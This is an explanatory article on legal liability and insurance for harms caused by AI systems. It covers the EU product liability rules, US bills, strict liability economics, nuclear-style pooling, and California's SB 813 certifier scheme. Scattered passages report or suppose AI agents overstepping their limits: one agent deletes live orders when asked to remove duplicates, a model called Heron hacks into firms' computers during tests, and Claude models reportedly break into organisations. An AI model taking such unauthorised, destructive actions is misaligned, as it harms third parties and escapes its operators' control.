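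On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs but withheld material such as advice on weapons. The ruling concerned public access to evidence and did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame. OpenAI has made a similar argument about the duty to warn in a Florida case over a 2025 university shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

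State governments have an easier case to make. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly for overstating the safety of its products (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). To win on that claim, a state generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But any penalties would go mainly to the states, not to the bereaved families.

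### The EU's new product liability rules

In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive settles the dispute over whether software is a product by defining it as one, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

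A victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier:

1. *Disclosure.* If the victim presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.
2. *Presumed defect.* The court presumes a defect if the company withholds that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
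3. *Presumed causation.* If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
4. *Excessive difficulty.* Technical complexity may make the case extremely hard to prove even after disclosure. The victim then only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

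Suppose the patient had the stroke in Rotterdam. An agent that wipes live orders when asked to remove duplicates has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way, so a Dutch court might presume it was defective. Orrin would be liable as the manufacturer. Larkfield would be liable too if the defect was in Heron, and the patient could then claim the full amount from either company. If neither had a base in the EU, the patient could sue an importer or an authorised representative. But the directive doesn't cover Pellworth, which only used the agent, so the patient would have to prove under Dutch law that Pellworth had been careless.

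Manufacturers are also liable for defects introduced by their later updates, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. They can escape liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. AI developers will probably rely on it often, because testing misses many defects. But the defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a developer can't use it merely because its own tests were poor.

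Under the directive, people, but not companies, can claim compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for the loss of data that they don't use for work. If the agent had deleted the patient's family photographs, the patient could claim for that loss, but the supplier couldn't claim for lost order records. The directive doesn't cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss.

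### The directive the EU abandoned

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, including claims against businesses that use AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, saying it foresaw no agreement. Several governments doubted that the EU needed a second liability law so soon after the AI Act and the new product liability rules, and the Commission was trying to reduce the regulatory burden on business. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, blamed lobbying by the technology industry.

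The withdrawal matters most for claims that the product rules don't cover, such as the Rotterdam patient's claim against Pellworth or a shop's claim for income lost because of an AI mistake. National courts will decide these claims under their own countries' laws, which differ in how much evidence a company has to hand over.

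## Would stricter liability or compulsory insurance make developers more careful?

Under existing law, an injured person usually has to prove that a product was defective or that somebody was careless. Making these claims easier to win would help victims and might also make developers more careful. Even some opponents of new AI rules want to rely on liability to keep AI safe. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new rules.

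### What a developer weighs up

Suppose Larkfield is about to release Heron, and the release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. For $20 million, Larkfield could add monitoring that halves the chance of an accident, which would cut the expected harm by $50 million. If Larkfield had to pay for all the harm, it would buy the monitoring, because the expected saving is more than the $20 million price.

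A negligence rule could have the same effect, because skipping such a cheap precaution would be careless under Learned Hand's test. But a court can't blame Larkfield for skipping a precaution that nobody outside the company has thought of. Under *strict liability*, Larkfield pays for the harm even if nobody can identify its mistake, so it has a reason to look for precautions that a judge would never hear about.

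Strict liability also affects whether a company releases a model at all. Suppose a release would bring $30 million in benefits but $50 million in expected harm, even after every sensible precaution. Under a negligence rule, a careful company could go ahead because it would owe nothing for any accident. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose money and would probably not release the model.

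### When the harm is more than the company can pay

This assumes that Larkfield can pay the full damages. If it is judgment-proof, with only $10 billion in assets, its own expected loss from the accident is $10 million. The monitoring would cut that to $5 million, so Larkfield wouldn't spend $20 million on it.

Now suppose the law requires Larkfield to buy $60 billion of insurance, and the insurer sets the premium at the loss it expects to pay. The monitoring cuts the premium from $60 million to $30 million, and that saving alone makes it worth buying. Larkfield also still saves the original $5 million, because an accident this large would use up the insurance and then Larkfield's own money.

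| Larkfield's situation | What it saves by adding the monitoring | Does it spend the $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| It could pay for all the harm | $50 million | Yes |
| It has $10 billion, under strict liability | $5 million | No |
| It has $10 billion, under a negligence rule that works perfectly | $10 million, because a careful company owes nothing | No |
| It also has $60 billion of cover, and the premium follows the risk | $35 million | Yes |
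| It also has $60 billion of cover at a fixed premium | $5 million | No |

In general, a precaution that costs *k* and lowers the probability of an accident by Δ*p* is worth buying under strict liability if

Δ*p* × *M* > *k*

where *M* is the money that victims could actually collect, up to the size of the harm. Here *M* has to exceed $40 billion.

Larkfield wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, since most of the $60 million premium would go toward covering strangers' losses that Larkfield could never have paid for. That is the main argument for making insurance compulsory. But compulsory insurance would work badly with a fixed premium, as in the last row. The insurer would pay the full cost of any accident up to $60 billion, and Larkfield would save nothing by being careful to avoid one. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*.

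There is good evidence that companies take less care when they can avoid paying for harm they cause. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold some parent companies responsible for pollution by their subsidiaries. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries then rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because the companies invested less in pollution controls.

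This problem is worse for some AI developers than for others. Google's parent company is worth trillions of dollars and could survive a $100 billion judgment, but a younger company that relies on its investors' money might not.

### Who would pay under the new proposals

American courts already apply strict liability to *abnormally dangerous* activities, meaning uncommon ones that create a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A company that blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for a neighbour's cracked walls, however careful it was. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training and deploying the most advanced AI systems should count as abnormally dangerous. A victim would have to prove that the system caused the injury, but not that anyone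 was careless.

In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill for state legislatures based on the same doctrine. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and stop them from using a model's autonomy as a defence. In a summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is kept inside the developer's laboratory. The institute also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms, which can't test or repair the model, and the bill would cancel such contracts.

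The proposals in Congress differ in whom they cover and for what:

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (introduced in 2025) | Developers, and sometimes the companies that use their systems | Harm from a defective AI product |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill (October 2026) | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking by agents |
| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | Developers | Harm that their agents do to third parties |
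| SAFE AI Act (draft, December 2026) | Developers | Unintended actions that their models take against third parties |

The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products, a status now in dispute, and let victims sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) identifies four kinds of claim: careless design, careless failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, and strict liability for a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. The victim would have to meet the usual standard of proof and show that the fault caused the harm. PolicyRisk adds that breaking a safety law would count as a defect and a court could sometimes infer a defect from the incident itself.

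Even the bill's strict liability claim requires proving a defect, which is much harder than proving that a model caused an injury. Companies that use AI would face less liability than developers. They could be liable for misusing a system or changing it without permission, but could otherwise ask to be dismissed from the lawsuit if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The bill's text also has a section on "unconscionable" contract terms that limit liability. The bill would override state law only where the two conflicted, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

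Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their AI agents, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The SAFE draft also protects third parties, through a clause on unintended actions that Hashim and colleagues call an ambitious liability regime.

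Product law fits these cases badly. If Heron breaks into an accounting firm's computers during an internal test, Larkfield hasn't sold anything to anyone, and "defective product" describes the failure poorly. The law that holds employers responsible for their employees' wrongs may be a better model. A hospital has to pay when its nurse carelessly injures a patient, even if it chose and trained the nurse well, though the patient has to show that the nurse did something wrong. A court could likewise ask whether Heron's action would have been wrongful if a person had done it. Breaking into a computer clearly would be, and nobody would need to explain what happened inside the neural network.

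Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would add criminal liability when AI agents hack, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party. Another Senate draft would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers and preempt state AI rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

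The dispute between these senators and the White House is partly about whether existing law is clear enough. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the think tank CNAS, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether developers are legally responsible for stopping their models from contributing to harm. A company can't easily take expected damages into account if its lawyers can't tell whether it would owe any.

### Damages for a near miss

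Making developers easier to sue doesn't give them more money to pay damages, so Weil also proposes charging them for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a small accident that could have been much worse, the court would add *punitive damages*, a payment on top of the victim's actual loss, to reflect the disaster the developer risked.

Suppose Heron has a 1% chance each year of causing a near miss that costs someone $5 million. It also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion, which nobody could pay. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million a year. To make Larkfield bear it, the court would have to charge an extra $1 billion for each near miss, because a 1% chance of paying $1 billion is worth $10 million. With *q* as the probability of the near miss, *p* as that of the disaster and *U* as the harm that nobody could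 repay, the extra award is

(*p* × *U*) / *q*

Larkfield can pay $1 billion, so the threat is credible. But it might respond by preventing only the near misses, for example by blocking the one type of theft that led to the lawsuit while leaving the underlying danger alone. Weil would therefore reserve the largest awards for accidents best prevented by measures that would also make a catastrophe less likely.

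American constitutional law is a bigger obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said punitive damages more than nine times the victim's loss would rarely be acceptable, and this award is 200 times the loss. In 2007 it added that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people who aren't part of the case. The Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, which helps Weil's argument, but perhaps not enough. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, so legislators would have to change that rule. Some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so the developer would have to pay the whole award itself.

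An award this large would also give a developer a strong reason to hide near misses, which is often easy to do. The proposal would work best if developers had to keep logs and outsiders checked them.

### When insurers reduce risk, and when they only spread it

Insurance mainly spreads losses among many customers, which doesn't automatically make anyone safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) tries to identify the conditions in which it also reduces harm. Trout works for AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, but AIUC didn't fund the research.

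To judge whether insurance would make developers more careful, we can first ask whether they already take too little care, for example because they couldn't pay for a disaster, expect a government rescue or are overconfident. If they do, an insurer could help correct that. We can then ask whether the insurer would do enough to outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. It can charge risky customers more, make them pay part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover them until they improve. It can also fund safety research.

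Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, because outsiders can't punish a company the way its injured customers already do. Frontier AI seems to be a good candidate for such insurance, because developers are racing for customers and each pays for safety research that its rivals can use for free. An insurer that covered all the developers would gain from that research whichever of them used it.

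The best evidence that insurance pricing can make owners more careful comes from petrol stations. Many American states ran public funds that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, and owners paid about the same whatever condition their tanks were in. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied what happened when a state closed its fund and owners had to buy private insurance instead. Insurers charged more for riskier tanks, and leaks fell by more than 20%. This may not work as well for frontier models, which are too few and too different from one another, and cause harm too rarely, for insurers to learn which ones are dangerous as they did with fuel tanks.

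Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example, and probably a closer parallel to AI. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurers long competed on price and relied on questionnaires that told them little about a customer's real security. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that after a break-in, lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, in case a plaintiff obtained the report. Insurers did start to demand better protection, such as a second login step, but only after ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020. Waiting until losses are frequent and expensive would be too late for a catastrophe.

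To account for some of these failures, Trout recommends a law that covers only a few large developers and only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A law that made many companies buy a little cover for everyday losses would achieve the least, because insurers would compete on price and have little reason to inspect anyone. The recommended law would encourage a single specialist insurer, because a monopoly can't lose a careless customer to a more lenient rival. Ideally, this insurer would be a *mutual*, which its customers own. The law would also ban *pure captives*, insurers that a company owns and uses only for itself, since a policy from Larkfield's own subsidiary might add no new money.

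### What insurers cover today

Insurers are most willing to cover small, countable mistakes. Tran reports that major insurers are piloting policies for losses from chatbots that invent facts. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling, through the start-up Armilla, a policy that pays when an AI tool performs much worse than expected. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018.

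Many ordinary business policies are starting to exclude harm from AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes injuries and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some policies, covering almost any use of AI. Cyber policies often exclude major attacks by foreign states, so they might not pay if a foreign government used a stolen model in such an attack.

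A developer can buy some insurance, but not nearly enough for a catastrophe. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3% of the harm in the Larkfield example.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, about 100 customers claim each year and the insurer pays close to $100 million. If all the customers use Heron and one flaw affects them all at once, the insurer might pay nothing for 99 years and $10 billion in the hundredth. The average is the same, but in the second case the insurer needs $10 billion ready from the start. A $60 billion policy for one developer would be about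 as large as the entire market for catastrophe bonds, through which investors take on the risk of hurricanes and other disasters, was at the end of 2025.

### How nuclear companies share the cost of an accident

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Insurers would offer only $60 million of liability cover for each reactor, and companies wouldn't build without protection from larger claims. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, limiting liability for an accident to $560 million and promising to pay $500 million of that itself. Reactor owners later took over the government's share. The current system has three layers:

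| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | A pool of private insurers, for a yearly premium | $500 million per site |
| Payments after an accident | The owners of every power reactor in the country | Up to about $158 million per reactor, but no more than about $25 million a year |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount |

With 94 reactors, the middle layer totals nearly $15 billion, but collecting it all would take more than six years. Owners may also owe an extra 5% for claims and legal costs. The law limits total liability to the first two layers, and Congress promises to consider how to compensate victims for the rest. In 2024, Congress extended the system to the end of 2065.

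Many countries let victims of a nuclear accident sue only the plant's operator. American law lets them sue others too, such as the maker of a faulty valve, but the same two layers pay on behalf of anyone who is liable. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an accident extraordinary, the companies give up their main defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. A similar rule for AI would spare the patient in Pellworth's case from working out which of three companies was to blame.

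The American nuclear insurance system has paid claims but has never faced a catastrophe. Insurers paid about $71 million over the Three Mile Island accident, and no reactor owner has ever had to contribute to the second layer of coverage. Japan has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident, roughly four times as much as the American system could raise.

Pooled payments also improve safety less than one might expect. Suppose five AI developers each promised to pay up to $10 billion after an accident at any of them. Victims could collect $50 billion, but Larkfield would still lose only $10 billion, so adding the $20 million monitoring would still reduce its expected payments by just $5 million. It would also reduce the other four developers' expected payments by a combined $20 million. Because the total saving of $25 million exceeds the cost of the monitoring,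 the group would benefit from pressing Larkfield to add it or sharing the cost.

After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because they feared that another accident anywhere would hurt them all. Its teams inspect each plant and privately grade it. Most utilities had their own territories, so they could share their methods without losing customers. AI developers, by contrast, compete directly, guard their methods and might face antitrust lawsuits if they jointly pressed a rival to slow down. An independent insurer could inspect all of them without passing secrets between them.

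### Oil spills and vaccines

After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress made polluters strictly liable for cleanup and damage, up to limits that depend on the ship or facility. The limit disappears if the polluter was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. Owners of larger ships must prove in advance that they can pay. If the polluter doesn't pay, a public fund does, and then tries to recover the money. Congress financed the fund mainly with a tax of a few cents on each barrel of oil. An AI law could similarly remove the limit on a developer's liability if the developer ignored its own safety framework.

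In the 1980s, lawsuits were driving vaccine manufacturers out of the market, so in 1986 Congress created a fund for people injured by childhood vaccines. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, and the fund has paid out more than $5 billion. If a listed injury appears within a set time after the vaccination, the victim doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. In return, victims generally can't sue a manufacturer over a vaccine's design.

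A flat tax on vaccines is a good way to fund compensation, but it gives manufacturers little reason to be careful, because a safe vaccine is taxed the same as a riskier one. The FDA therefore has to keep vaccines safe. A flat tax on AI companies would also give them little reason to be careful. Tran also doubts whether public money should support private AI risks as it does vaccines, since AI doesn't always bring comparable public benefits.

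### Can anyone price the risk?

Without a record of AI catastrophes, an insurer's premium would be partly a guess. If the insurer guessed that Heron's chance of causing the $100 billion accident was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, monitoring would reduce the premium by only $3 million, and Larkfield would skip it. If the insurer guessed 1 in 2,000, the reduction would be $15 million, which together with the $5 million Larkfield saves on its own account would just cover the cost of monitoring. In this example, the insurer can underestimate the risk by a factor of two without removing the incentive to monitor, but not by a factor of ten.

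Insurers have priced unfamiliar risks before. When they covered the first commercial nuclear reactors, they had almost no record of accidents and relied on engineers' judgement. AI insurers could use the results of model evaluations in a similar way. Without insurance, the risk estimate would be no better, because Larkfield would make it alone and has a commercial interest in a low number. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money, though perhaps only after many years of collecting premiums.

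### Open models and lost benefits

Strict liability would be hardest on developers of open-weight models. A university that published a model could owe damages for what a stranger did with an altered copy years later. Few insurers would cover that risk, so compulsory insurance might end open release even for models that do far more good than harm.

A narrower rule would avoid much of the damage. The law could apply only to catastrophic harm and to models above a high capability threshold, and could make the developer pay only if the harm would have been unlikely without its model. The university would then not be liable for a crime that could have been committed with any of ten other models. But if an open model gave thousands of people a new way to start an epidemic, the developer should have to take that danger into account when deciding whether to publish it.

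Closed models raise a related problem, because their developers don't receive all the benefits they create. If a model brings society $500 million, of which its developer earns $100 million, and has an expected harm of $150 million, society gains from the release, but the developer would lose money on it under strict liability. Supporters of strict liability could answer that the makers of most useful inventions also receive only part of the benefits, and that governments can reward the rest separately, for example by paying for medical research. That is reasonable in principle, but a developer would face the liability immediately and might never receive the subsidy.

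### Damages that come too late

Lawsuits over big accidents can last for decades. An Alaskan jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1994, five years after it happened. The Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million in 2008, and many of the fishermen in the case had died by then. A manager who decides whether to release Heron this month may have left Larkfield long before a court assigns any blame.

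Insurance deals with the delay between a release and any judgment better than liability alone, because the developer pays its premium before the release. The manager has to explain a $60 million bill today instead of a possible judgment in 2045. A policy could also pay victims quickly and let the companies argue about blame afterwards.

Neither stricter liability nor compulsory insurance helps with the worst disasters, which money couldn't repair and which the courts and insurers might not survive. An insurer's incentive to prevent harm also stops growing once losses exceed the policy limit. If a policy covers up to $60 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $70 billion accident as in a $10 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to care which of the two a precaution would prevent.

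## Can liability replace regulation, or do the pieces need each other?

Some officials would rely on lawsuits instead of new AI rules, and some companies would accept new rules in return for fewer lawsuits. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell set out four factors for choosing between the two: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits everyday accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

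### The four conditions applied to frontier AI

Liability works well when a company understands its risks better than officials do, because it leaves the company to choose its own precautions. Larkfield certainly knows Heron better than any agency does, though nobody knows much about the chance of a catastrophe. Government weapons experts may know better than Larkfield does which answers would help someone build a bomb, and an agency that receives every developer's incident reports can see patterns that no single developer can.

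Larkfield could easily compensate a hospital patient who got the wrong dose, but it couldn't pay for the harm from a pandemic, so the threat of damages would do too little to deter it from risking one.

*Chance of a lawsuit.* Victims can't sue if they don't know who harmed them. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins, and investigators might never trace an epidemic to one chatbot conversation. In the earlier example, $20 million of monitoring prevents $50 million of expected harm. Even if Larkfield could pay in full, it would buy the monitoring only if it expected victims to sue successfully more than 40% of the time. At 25%, the monitoring would save it only $12.5 million in damages.

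A regulator bears the administrative cost of checking companies that never hurt anyone, whereas a court looks only at cases in which harm has occurred. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) argues that this makes negligence cheaper to enforce and lets courts examine each case in more detail. The saving is large when there are thousands of small software companies to check, but small when there are about five frontier developers. However, lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that victims get only about half of the money that tort cases award, compared with 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme.

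Liability therefore looks adequate for many ordinary accidents, such as a bad medication order, as long as the victim can get the evidence. For catastrophes, the second and third conditions point strongly to regulation, and the other two do little to offset them.

Regulation has its own weakness, because officials have to write rules without knowing each company's risks. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that neither tool was necessarily better and that using both was generally best. Suppose a regulator requires every developer to buy the $20 million monitoring. A developer with few assets that would otherwise have skipped it now has to comply. Larkfield knows that Heron has an unusual flaw that would cost another $5 million to fix. The regulator doesn't know about the flaw, so only the prospect of damages gives Larkfield a financial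 reason to fix it.

### What each supplies to the other

A patient who sues Larkfield can ask the court to order it to hand over its audits and incident reports. An auditor's note that staff ignored three alarms would help prove carelessness, and without the audit there might be no record that they did. Lawsuits can also inform regulators. In the 1990s, Minnesota's lawsuit against cigarette makers brought out millions of pages of internal documents that health officials had never seen. But Ball points out that most cases end in dismissal or a settlement, and regulators may learn nothing from a confidential settlement.

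Safety frameworks can influence what a court considers reasonable care. If Larkfield promised to test every new version of Heron and skipped one, the patient could use the promise against it, although a broken company rule doesn't prove negligence by itself. If most developers ran a certain test, Larkfield would also have to explain why it didn't.

Following industry practice doesn't always protect a company from liability, though. In 1928 two tugs each lost a barge in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise hold five AI developers liable even if their safety frameworks were all equally weak.

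Most American courts treat an unexcused breach of a safety law as negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury. They don't normally treat compliance as proof of care, since the law may set only a minimum. The state frontier AI laws may not help many victims win negligence claims, because they mostly require documents and reports, and a late report rarely causes an injury.

Insurers need audits too. An insurer setting the premium for Heron would learn little from an audit report with the important parts redacted, so it would probably insist on the full version. It could then refuse cover until Larkfield fixed the problems, which would give Larkfield some reason to follow the auditor's advice even where no regulator can order a correction.

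### How they get in each other's way

Liability gives a company a reason not to write documents that could help a victim's case. A developer may tell its auditor less, or publish a framework too vague to violate. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms.

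Lawmakers could keep an auditor's opinions out of court while letting victims use the logs and other facts. American courts already treat air accident reports roughly this way. Minimum standards for frameworks would also stop a company from protecting itself by promising nothing.

Regulation weakens liability most directly when compliance becomes a defence. A court can ignore compliance, treat it as one piece of evidence, presume that a compliant company was careful, or dismiss the case. A stronger defence gives companies more reason to join a voluntary scheme, but less reason to do anything the scheme doesn't require.

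### Dean Ball's bargain

Ball proposes to use that defence as payment for accepting oversight. If Larkfield joined, the scheme would work like this:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private certifiers. They must have technical and legal expertise and be independent of the AI industry.
2. Larkfield chooses a certifier and meets its published standards for safety and security. The certifier audits Larkfield once a year.
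3. While the certificate lasts, victims can't sue Larkfield in tort for harm done by people who misuse Heron.
4. Larkfield loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier can also withdraw the certificate if Larkfield stops complying.
5. The commission periodically reviews each certifier and can revoke a negligent one's licence, which also ends the protection of every developer it certified.

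A hospital couldn't sue Larkfield if a gang used Heron to shut down the hospital's computers, but it could if Heron broke into them during one of Larkfield's own tests. Pellworth's deleted orders are harder to classify, because the employee gave the agent an ordinary instruction and didn't obviously misuse the agent.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company over a swindler's calls, and Ball thinks it would be just as unreasonable to hold an AI developer liable for everything people do with a general-purpose technology. Lawsuits also tend to target whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, ran partly on an Anthropic model, and Ball expects someone harmed by the agent would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed. Judges and juries without technical expertise would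 then write the first real safety standards for AI, starting from whichever accident happened to reach court.

One weakness of the telephone comparison is that a phone company carries a swindler's call without taking part in it, while Heron can recognise many criminal requests and refuse them. Ball's own list of developers' tasks includes watching for illicit requests and resisting jailbreaks. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas an AI developer could choose not to join.

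Suppose a new filter would cost Larkfield $2 million a year and prevent $6 million of harm from misuse, but the certifier doesn't require it. Larkfield would have a good reason to buy the filter if it could be sued, but not if its certificate protected it from lawsuits. The scheme therefore depends on certifiers finding most of the precautions that liability would have encouraged and updating their standards quickly.

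Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the full protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, courts might only presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. By Shavell's conditions, this approach removes liability where it works best, since Larkfield could pay for a $100 million accident but not for a $100 billion one. The limit would at least let courts hear the worst cases.

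### What happened to SB 813

California considered a broader version of this bargain in SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. Fathom, which promotes private verification and where Ball was a fellow, backed the bill. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would approve private certifiers, and a certificate would be a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

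Ball's proposal would protect only developers, only against claims over misuse, and not if they were grossly negligent. The bill had none of these limits. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff imagined a company that put self-driving cars on the road despite noticing serious safety problems with their certified software. Under the bill, if a car killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't win damages from the company or the developer. The staff also expected certifiers to compete by lowering their standards, and noted that Fathom itself hoped to become a certifier.

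Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, argued that the defence was unnecessary because a developer could already tell a court that it had met a good standard. The argument is sound, though the group's members earn money from such lawsuits. The technology industry also opposed the bill, and TechNet, a trade association, preferred established international standards bodies. Academics and other experts who supported the bill replied that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies, and that independent experts could update their standards while still answering to the government.

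McNerney then weakened the protection in stages:

| Version | What a certificate or audit would do in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Create a presumption that the developer took due care, which the victim could rebut |
| January 2026 | Nothing listed |
| The law of September 2026 | Count as relevant evidence, but not settle the case |

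Even the April version offered developers little, because a victim who alleges negligence already has to prove it, and any contrary evidence that the court accepted could have overcome the presumption. The January version no longer lists the presumption, as summarized in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). TechNet now complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives". Amendments in July added the clause on evidence, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) shows.

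The bill passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and no senator voted against the final text. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The framework is voluntary and starts on 1 January, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for the certifiers, which the law calls IVOs.

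According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the final text contains no protection from lawsuits and doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier. The fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim. Larkfield could therefore cite an audit as evidence that it took care, and a patient could presumably respond with what the auditor found. This keeps the incentive to go beyond the standard, but a developer's main reasons to join are now customers' trust and perhaps a lower insurance premium.

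### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

If the federal government approved AI models, developers would probably argue that approval should protect them from lawsuits under state law. The Supreme Court has reached opposite results on this question for medical devices and drugs.

Federal approval of a product can block liability claims over it. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The doctor had inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding procedure, which took an average of 1,200 hours of review per device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that Riegel's claims over the design and label couldn't go ahead, because Congress had barred states from adding to the federal requirements for devices and a jury's verdict counted as such an addition.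 Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the federal requirements. The ruling also doesn't protect the makers of most devices that the FDA clears through a quicker procedure, which mainly checks that a device resembles one already on sale.

Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it enter an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of this danger but didn't forbid the method. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court voted 6 to 3 to let her keep her award of more than $6 million. Congress had written no similar bar on lawsuits over prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. The Court added that the FDA can't watch thousands of drugs closely, and that lawsuits reveal unknown dangers.

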